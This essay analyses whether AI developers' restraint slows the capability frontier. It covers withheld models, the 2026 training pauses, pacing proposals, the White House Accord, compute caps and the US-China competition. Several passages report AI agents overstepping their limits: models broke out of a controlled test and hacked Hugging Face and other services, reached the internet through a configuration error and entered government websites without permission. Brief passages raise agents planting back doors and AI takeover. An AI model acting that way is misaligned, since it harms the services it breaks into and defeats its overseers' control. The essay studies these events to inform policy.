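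In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

OpenAI had described its method in a paper and acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce the result. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, released their own model of the same size, which had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September. The public therefore went without such a model for about six months, and OpenAI's last ten weeks of restraint denied people very little.

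Developers kept building larger models after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019. That August, Nvidia announced that it had trained a model of the same design with more than five times as many parameters, and OpenAI went on to build GPT-3, which it described the following May. The delay did give OpenAI time to study misuse. In November 2019, it reported that it had found no strong evidence of any, which could mean that the caution worked or that the danger had been small.

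Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, later explaining that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it gained a million users in five days. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

If Claude was ready for customers by the end of May 2022, Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot boom by six months at most. The delay may have been shorter, because ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, and an earlier Claude might have attracted less attention. Google also held back a chatbot, LaMDA, so OpenAI decided when the public would get one, much as the simple claim predicts. Anthropic's decision had even less effect on the frontier, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then tested it for seven months.

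Anthropic may even have sped up OpenAI's release of ChatGPT without releasing anything itself. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Because developers react to what they believe their rivals have, rumours about a withheld model can have some of the effect of a release.

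### Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic let about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. It also gave access for the same purpose to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

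OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days later. AISI, the British government institute, found the two models similarly good at hacking, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Paying customers could use GPT-5.5, though with safeguards meant to block malicious requests. Anthropic's decision therefore set the public frontier in hacking back by about two weeks.

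Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos to the public in June. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. The public could therefore use this kind of hacking ability only through services with safeguards until September, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete cyberattack tools.

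Those five months mattered most for limiting misuse, because Anthropic's partners could look for flaws before attackers had a comparable model that nobody could take away. It is unclear how much of that time came from the restriction itself, since Z.ai had another American company's model to copy. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Z.ai might have had its model ready somewhat sooner.

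Governments also took notice that Anthropic had judged its own product too dangerous to sell, and the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. A release with safeguards might not have had this political effect. The restriction did not lower the capability frontier, since Anthropic's own staff continued to use the model.

### Training pauses after the summer's accidents

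In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided case by case what else could resume.

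OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety experiments into the more secure systems first, so its capability research was probably delayed the longest.

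On August 7, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. The pause covered only part of the company's work, and OpenAI did not expect others to wait. At the August briefing, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described great urgency to move the field forward and to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September 11. Demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

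Anthropic had paused some training too. After disclosing three incidents of its own in July, it stopped outside parties' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier. Most of this work had resumed by around the start of September, when the company described the pauses, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

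Two leading rivals had thus slowed down at roughly the same time, which would be unexpected if the strong form of the claim were true. But each company was reacting to its own agents' behaviour, not to the other's pause. Anthropic's pauses followed the July incidents, while OpenAI did not announce its two-week pause until mid-August. OpenAI's example might have encouraged Anthropic to disclose its pauses, however, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought the two companies were competing to look more attentive to safety.

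Others attributed the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter from lab employees. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested that the letter had succeeded but hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that case-by-case decisions were only a first step and that the field needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

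Less affected rivals kept going, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 came within two points of Anthropic's best public model in August. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around the start of September, so a company that had paused some training could still raise the public frontier with models that were already far along.

### OpenAI's second pause

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had also disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. It paused training of its most advanced models in the week of September 21, and on September 28 it delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model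 over security concerns*).

This looked more like the restraint that the theories describe. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models and kept a commercial product off the market while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Altman had already discussed with staff whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to a Bloomberg report that Siddiqui cites. No joint pause followed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on October 24 that training had restarted, about a month after it stopped.

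A month is a large part of the gap between American developers, yet in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was only three index points behind Anthropic's newest model. OpenAI may have lost little ground because a model released in November could have finished most of its training before the pause. If so, the effect of the pause would appear only in later models.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

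On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is still dissatisfied in January. Accidents had prompted the summer's pauses, but not this delay.

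Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

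Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, given how small the leads are. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the delay in reaching dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Both could be right, because Amodei is describing what the company gives up and Lifland is estimating how much later the danger arrives. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's commercial lead while slowing the frontier very little. During the delay, Anthropic's remaining researchers can still run experiments, and its chips can do other work. A run that starts in January can use any improvements they find, so the resulting model may be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

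The shorter-sounding measure may matter more, because it applies to every new model. If a new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster than the old one, waiting 14 days to use it sets them back by only 14 − 14/1.2, or about 2.3 days, because they keep working with the old model in the meantime. If the new model doubles their speed, the same wait sets them back by 7 days. The loss therefore grows as AI does more of the research.

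Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay full research automation by about two months and the white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would cover every small improvement to a model.

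OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but called it imperative to continue building smarter AI. No other developer is known to have postponed a training run in reply.

This case is too recent to judge. On December 5 the six weeks were not yet over, and any model from the postponed run is still months away, so the delay cannot have affected the public frontier yet. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a pretraining run and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause after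 such a public statement.

| What the developer held back | How long | What rivals did meanwhile | What happened to the public frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: full GPT-2, 2019 | Almost 9 months | A team from Brown released a copy after 6 months | Stayed lower for about 6 months |
| Anthropic: first Claude, 2022–23 | About 10 months | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Rose up to 6 months later than it might have |
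| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 2 months, until a safer version came out | OpenAI matched its hacking ability after 16 days | Stayed lower in hacking for 16 days |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | 2 weeks, and longer for the largest run | Anthropic also paused some training, while SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 | Continued to rise |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Several weeks | OpenAI also paused some training, then released GPT-6 Astra | Continued to rise |
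| OpenAI: training of its most advanced models, autumn 2026 | About a month | No joint pause followed | No clear effect by November |
| Anthropic: next pretraining run, 2026–27 | At least 6 weeks | OpenAI proposed shared limits | Too early to tell |

### Withholding a model and not building it

Withholding a finished model prevents public misuse and copying, but the company's own researchers can still use it in their work. AI was already helping considerably at Anthropic. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in the same period of 2024, according to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report. More code does not mean proportionally more progress, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified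 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI's help, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Withholding a model might temporarily speed up a developer's research. OpenAI ran short of computing power when demand for GPT-6 Astra surged. If it had kept Astra in-house, it could have used some of those chips for experiments. It would also have lost revenue that pays for new chips, so the gain might not have lasted. But if a company has plenty of investors' money, withholding a model can advance the overall frontier while leaving the best publicly available model less capable than it would otherwise be.

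Unlike withholding a trained model, not training one, or training it later, leaves the company with nothing stronger to use in developing the next generation. Followers can still copy the models already on sale. Not training or delaying training also avoids dangers that begin before release. OpenAI had not released the models that hacked Hugging Face, so withholding them from customers did not prevent the attack.

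By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

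Mills's sources are anonymous, and people worried about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the public has seen some of what these models can do, since an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic spokesperson did not dispute that internal models pose a danger, and told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

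The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. This would add a condition to the waiting period that Amodei wants. Companies could still take time to install safeguards, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals would not get a head start.

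Patel's main argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. Patel reasons that if a company's monitoring cannot catch a user who wants help with a bioweapon, it cannot be relied on to notice many agents planting back doors in the next model.

Patel's argument is probably too simple. A model that reliably obeys its user is much less dangerous when that user is an Anthropic researcher than when it is a terrorist. Internal use also involves fewer people, whom the company can vet. Some models could be safe enough for research long before they were safe to sell. The argument is much stronger for models that act against their users' wishes, as the agents in the summer's incidents did, because a company's own research systems are among the worst places to run them.

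Patel also expects companies to release less as progress speeds up. Preparing a release takes safeguards, legal work, agreements with cloud companies and training on skills that customers want but researchers don't need. This work slows a company that is racing to improve its models. Releases may also provoke a backlash if each one threatens more jobs. Faster progress also means that the same delay leaves customers further behind the company's best model. At the doubled rate that METR estimated, a model that customers get three months late is as far behind as one six months late would have been a year before.

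Mandatory release would give outsiders a much better view of the frontier and more time to find flaws in a model before its developer used it to build the next one. It would also give trailing developers a stronger model to copy and criminals who get around the safeguards a more capable one to use. Patel wants the rule for the whole industry. A company that adopted it alone would slow its own research and give rivals access to each of its best models at least 90 days before using that model to build a better one.

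### Does a leader's speed drive the others?

Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If so, a leader that slows down relieves some of the pressure on its rivals. The simple claim that the most permissive developer sets the industry's capability level leaves out this effect, because it assumes that each developer chooses its level independently.

A leader gives rivals something to learn from and copy, but it also threatens to take their customers. This commercial pressure is hard to measure, though the story of ChatGPT suggests it can be strong even when the supposed leader has released nothing. It would weaken only if rivals believed the leader had slowed down.

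Amodei thinks the good a leading company does by its example outweighs this effect, and that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same admission, arguing that Anthropic's racing leads others to race for superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which Mowshowitz considers badly inadequate. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example from second place, with somewhat less force. On that view, Anthropic could slow down a little, keep most of its influence and put less pressure on its competitors.

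Some participants on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, want Anthropic to go much further. In their scenario, it stops improving its models for three months, devotes all its resources to safety, lets outsiders check that it is doing so, and asks the other developers to join. Altman and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, have both said roughly that they would stop if others did, so the announcement would put them under great pressure to join. Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies might carry on, but could not catch up much in that time. Governments would conclude that the danger was real, as some did when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

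Sceptics reply that Anthropic could make such a pause only once, and that other developers would probably not follow. Supporters point out that the company's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude seems to have helped its business. But customers seem more likely to admire a company for refusing the Pentagon than to stay loyal to one that has stopped improving its product.

In a reply to StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley supposes that AI development has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic leads it quickly and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. On these rough numbers, the chance falls by 20 points if Anthropic stops and no other developer does.

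Stopping could still be worthwhile if it might start a joint slowdown. Say that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, an invented figure. If q is the probability that others join in, stopping is better when

0.60 + q × (0.95 − 0.60) > 0.80,

which requires q to be above 57 percent. If a rival would do nearly as well as Anthropic, with a 75 percent chance of a good outcome, then q needs to exceed only 25 percent.

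The case for carrying on depends heavily on how much better Anthropic expects to do than its rivals. Supporters of a pause think the difference is small. They argue that if making AI safe is fairly easy, any leader will manage it, because none wants to lose control of its own systems, and that if it is very hard, it matters little which company fails. The difference is largest between these extremes, where one company's care could decide the outcome. Amodei places the problem roughly there when he writes that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI.

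A short pause is less risky for the leading developer than an indefinite one because the developer can resume. Anthropic would probably lose first place if it paused for three months, since the American companies are so close to one another. But OpenAI stopped training its top models for a month and remained near the front, which is modest evidence that a company can pause for a few weeks without ruin. No joint pause followed, so the example isn't evidence that one company's pause leads others to pause.

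How seriously others take a pause depends partly on how much it costs the company. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a work of fiction, imagines a halt that gets the world's attention because it wipes out more than half of the company's value. When Amodei announced the real six-week delay, Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, and many things could have moved its price, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, and rivals have little reason to read it as a sign of alarm. Companies can more easily repeat a delay they can afford, but it is a weaker signal to their rivals.

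### What would have happened otherwise?

Nobody outside the companies knows what the developer and its rivals would have done without the restraint in any of these cases, so outsiders can't measure what it achieved. OpenAI might have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons even if its safety staff hadn't objected. Anthropic might have had to move the start of its training run from November to January anyway, since large runs often need more preparation than expected.

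The causes of the summer's pauses are especially hard to separate because both companies had similar accidents within weeks of each other. One company may have influenced the other, or both may have been alarmed by the same thing. Both explanations could be true, since the companies also shared news of their incidents and many of their employees had signed the same letter.

A lack of visible reaction proves little either. GPT-5.5 must have been nearly finished when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its release doesn't show how OpenAI responds to restraint. If a rival had quietly slowed its next training run in April, outsiders would see the effect only months later, when the model came out slightly later or scored slightly lower than it otherwise would have. Such a change would be easy to miss because several models come out each month and the leaders are only a few index points apart.

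Public scores also cannot show what happened to the frontier, which by late 2026 was well ahead of anything on sale. In principle, the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could record when a company plans to start each large run, how much compute it has set aside and how capable its best internal model is. They could then note what changes when the company or a rival announces a delay. If several companies gave evaluators this access before the next pause, researchers could compare each company's plans with what it did afterwards.

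## Who would have to be bound for the level to fall?

A common rule keeps the developers it covers level with one another, but everyone outside it can still carry on. Suppose a rule caps some developers at capability level c, and at least one of them would build right up to the cap. Write U for the highest level that any developer outside the rule is both willing and able to reach. The industry's level is then

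L = max(c, U).

Lowering the cap lowers the industry's level only until the cap reaches the level of the most capable developer it doesn't bind. Developers outside the cap also improve as they get more chips and better methods, so even a well-chosen cap works only until one of them passes it.

### Four circles of developers

If the cap of 50 on the Artificial Analysis index covered only Anthropic, OpenAI would lead, three points below Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI gained five points with its latest model, so another gain of that size would raise the public frontier above its old level, probably within weeks or a few months.

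If the cap also covers OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it has its full effect at first. In October SpaceXAI had no model above 50, Moonshot AI's best scored 46 and Meta's scored 44. SpaceXAI would probably be the first to exceed the cap, since it has plenty of chips and was close behind Anthropic in August. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk". This is a fair description of a slowdown without SpaceXAI, but it would be too strong if only Meta were left out, because Meta is much further behind.

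The third circle covers every company under a democratic government, which adds SpaceXAI, Meta, Amazon and France's Mistral. The strongest developers left outside it are Chinese, and on most measures they trail by three to ten months. Unlike the smaller circles, this one leaves Chinese companies no active American leader to learn from. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First*, a newsletter essay, calls the same effect on open models plausible but speculative.

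If China joins as well, every developer now near the frontier is covered. The remaining danger is a secret programme in a participating country, or a small developer elsewhere that waits for training to get cheaper. If better methods cut training costs three- to tenfold a year and chips also improve, a developer that can spend a hundredth of the original model's cost would wait roughly two to three years. A secret programme with plenty of chips could be much faster.

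| Developers under the rule | Who would take the lead | Rough time until it passes the old frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Weeks to a few months |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | SpaceXAI | A few months |
| All companies under democratic governments | Moonshot AI or another Chinese company | 3 to 10 months, or about a year if it relies on American progress |
| The same companies and all Chinese ones | A secret programme, or a small developer elsewhere | 2 to 3 years for a small developer, unknown for a secret programme |

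The times assume that the covered developers stop completely. They are based on public models, so they could be wrong if the companies' unreleased models are further apart than their public ones.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (under its old name, xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord therefore covers every American developer with a model near the frontier, including the one that seems least likely to slow down voluntarily.

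It calls for four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. This covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
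4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord does not limit speed or capability, so a company could satisfy all four layers while doubling its rate of progress. In terms of the formula, the accord covers most of the developers who would have to be bound but sets no value for c.

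The accord might still delay a particular model. A company that took the first layer seriously would hold back a model that kept breaking into other systems, much as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing. The company would decide how long the delay lasted, since the accord creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump described it as morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

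### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that lab employees signed in July, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asks for an international effort to develop these tools, but it binds nobody to slow down. One signatory, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

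In September, Amodei proposed three steps, each involving a wider group than the last. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They check finished models, training processes and whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

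The first step doesn't limit anyone's capability, but a rival that could rely on the evaluators' findings would have less reason to suspect secret progress. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's evaluators have no such backing, though they could still embarrass a company that broke its promises.

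Competition law could obstruct the second step. Companies that agree to limit what they develop may violate antitrust rules, and some people think the president could use those rules to stop them. Leicht wants the government to remove such barriers and then write the industry's consensus into law, so that no company can defect. The industry would first have to agree on what to limit, which could be capability, computing power or the share of compute that goes into new systems. In mid-September, Leicht saw little interest from Trump and doubted that Congress would act in time.

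### Amodei's proposed law

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-driven research and a broader provision for pacing frontier development. According to the details Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

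This law would go much further than the accord because it would apply to companies that don't want to take part, and the government could enforce it. It would also cover models that companies don't release. But as an American law, it would not bind Moonshot AI's research in Beijing, so it belongs to the third circle at most.

The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

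The wait could greatly shorten the American lead. In early December, Moonshot's best model was 93 days behind on one index. If American companies had to wait 90 days after releasing a model before using it in their own research, a rival 93 days behind could start using an equally strong model only three days after them. The American advantage would be bigger in practice, because the wait would probably begin when training ended, which is usually some time before release, and because American companies have more chips on which to run copies of the model. But a much longer wait could let Chinese companies be the first to use a given level of capability for research.

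It is also hard to check whether a company is waiting. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any limit on research by running forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland therefore wants companies to report how much compute they use for capability research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors to verify the reports.

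Once such reports exist, governments could cap the share of compute that goes to capability research. In Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), an example company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration they expect when AI automates AI research, by about a year. They think a year's delay is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

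### Limiting what followers are able to do

If a government cannot make a foreign company more cautious, it can try to limit the company's capabilities. Export controls on chips lower U in the formula without the follower's consent. They slow a follower down but do not cap its capabilities, because it can still use the chips it has, smuggle in more or find more efficient methods.

Controls may limit research and everyday use sooner than they limit a single training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that a country's total number of chips matters less than how many it can gather for one developer. When the largest American training cluster had about 100,000 chips, CSIS judged that China could match it and perhaps keep up with clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. If current trends continue, a frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to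 assemble.

China's own chip industry is unlikely to close the gap soon. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is far behind the cutting edge, partly because the most advanced production depends on a machine that only one company, based in the Netherlands, has managed to build. The forecast also calls American enforcement mediocre and predicts that China will keep using smuggled chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants three bills to tighten controls, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

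Controls have a less clear effect on the chance of an agreement. In Anthropic's account of two possible futures for 2028, talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed if the United States has tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation. A weaker rival might have more reason to negotiate, and in Gan's model an agreement lasts longer between unequal countries because each has more time to respond to cheating. But in Leicht and Singer's discussion, Beijing is hostile to pacing partly because it fiercely opposes American containment. A chip policy that gives the United States time to slow down could therefore make China less willing to slow down with it.

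### Can a slowdown fit inside the American lead?

Amodei's answer for democratic countries is that they can slow down, but only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, as Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports. Simple arithmetic shows how much time this gives them. Suppose the leaders are G months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their former speed, while the follower moves at a fraction f of that same speed. If f is greater than s, the follower draws level after

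T = G / (f − s)

months. By then, the frontier is (1 − s)T months later than it would have been. The table uses a six-month lead and leaders that slow to half speed.

| Follower's speed | Time until it draws level | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the leaders' old speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 50% or less | Never | Grows for as long as the leaders stay slow |

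In the first row, the delay equals the six-month lead, and it would be the same if the leaders slowed to a quarter speed or stopped. A gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Chinese companies can keep their full speed without American progress to learn from, even a 12-month lead would allow only one extra year. Getting two would require that Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, that chip controls slow them further, or that China join in.

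The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two would not be nearly enough. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. If the leaders were 12 months ahead and slowed to half speed while a follower slowed to 75 percent, the delay would be two years, which might satisfy Amodei but not Lifland. The two mainly disagree about how much time safety research needs. They are closer on whether an American slowdown would slow China, although how much it would do so matters more to Amodei, whose plan relies more on the lead.

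The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, the American lead has to last only as long as the negotiations. But a pause would shrink that lead fastest if Chinese companies did not need American progress, and American negotiators would then have less to offer.

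*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that measuring the American lead over China in months understates the American advantage, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. American labs could then match Chinese research with under a third of their compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a similar, tenfold compute advantage and puts the cost of the concrete safety rules people have proposed at perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

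If American labs are almost twice as fast on their own, their lead should keep growing, yet Chinese companies have stayed within months of them. Chinese companies may be getting much of their progress from American work, in which case an American slowdown would slow both countries. Or the advantage in speed may be smaller than Parrack estimates, and the United States would lose its lead sooner if it slowed down. Parrack also warns that the lead is largely an illusion if China can distil American models or steal their weights, and sees time to improve security as one of the benefits of pacing.

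### Gifts to China and gifts to incumbents

Trump has been unwilling to risk any of the American lead over China. According to Fortune (2026), he cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary model reviews in May over worries that its text would "get in the way of that lead", and later signed a revised version. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's plan would make the United States less likely to reach superintelligence first. This argument is strongest if Chinese companies are close behind and can continue at full speed without American models. If they depend on those models, a slowdown would still shrink the American lead but might never let China overtake.

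Leavy also fears for American open-weight models. Amodei wants someone to remain responsible for a model and able to withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Slowing American open-weight development could well widen that lead. But downloads measure how widely people use a model, not how capable it is, and China could dominate open-weight models without setting the frontier.

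Other critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect themselves. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that calls for pacing may be sincere but argues that extra time would also help the frontier labs strategically. Karpf doubts that anyone can rely on the industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei, despite his concern about safety, did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

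Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on what the rule limits. A wait that applies only to models well beyond existing ones mostly burdens the leader and gives followers time to catch up, so Anthropic would be accepting a disadvantage. Mandatory tests and evaluators for every developer would burden small companies more than large ones. A cap that stopped followers before they reached the leaders' current level would protect the leaders most. The shorter the followers' lag, the more a leader gains from such a cap, because its lead would otherwise disappear within months.

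### Is the lead worth racing for?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the idea that powerful countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and gives safety research less chance to work. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, and they prefer cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence.

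Short lags help their case, because a country can hardly turn a lead into lasting power if its rival closes the gap within months. The strongest reply is that AI-driven research might turn a small lead into a huge one before the rival catches up. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, asks for more detail about what a lead would achieve. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and engineers to produce drones. A very large American lead could also be dangerous, because Beijing might act against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent.

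China has not accepted a common limit. Its foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for pacing as "fearmongering", though Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks this may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not limit either country's capability, but it could give Chinese officials early evidence of the accidents that led American companies to pause.
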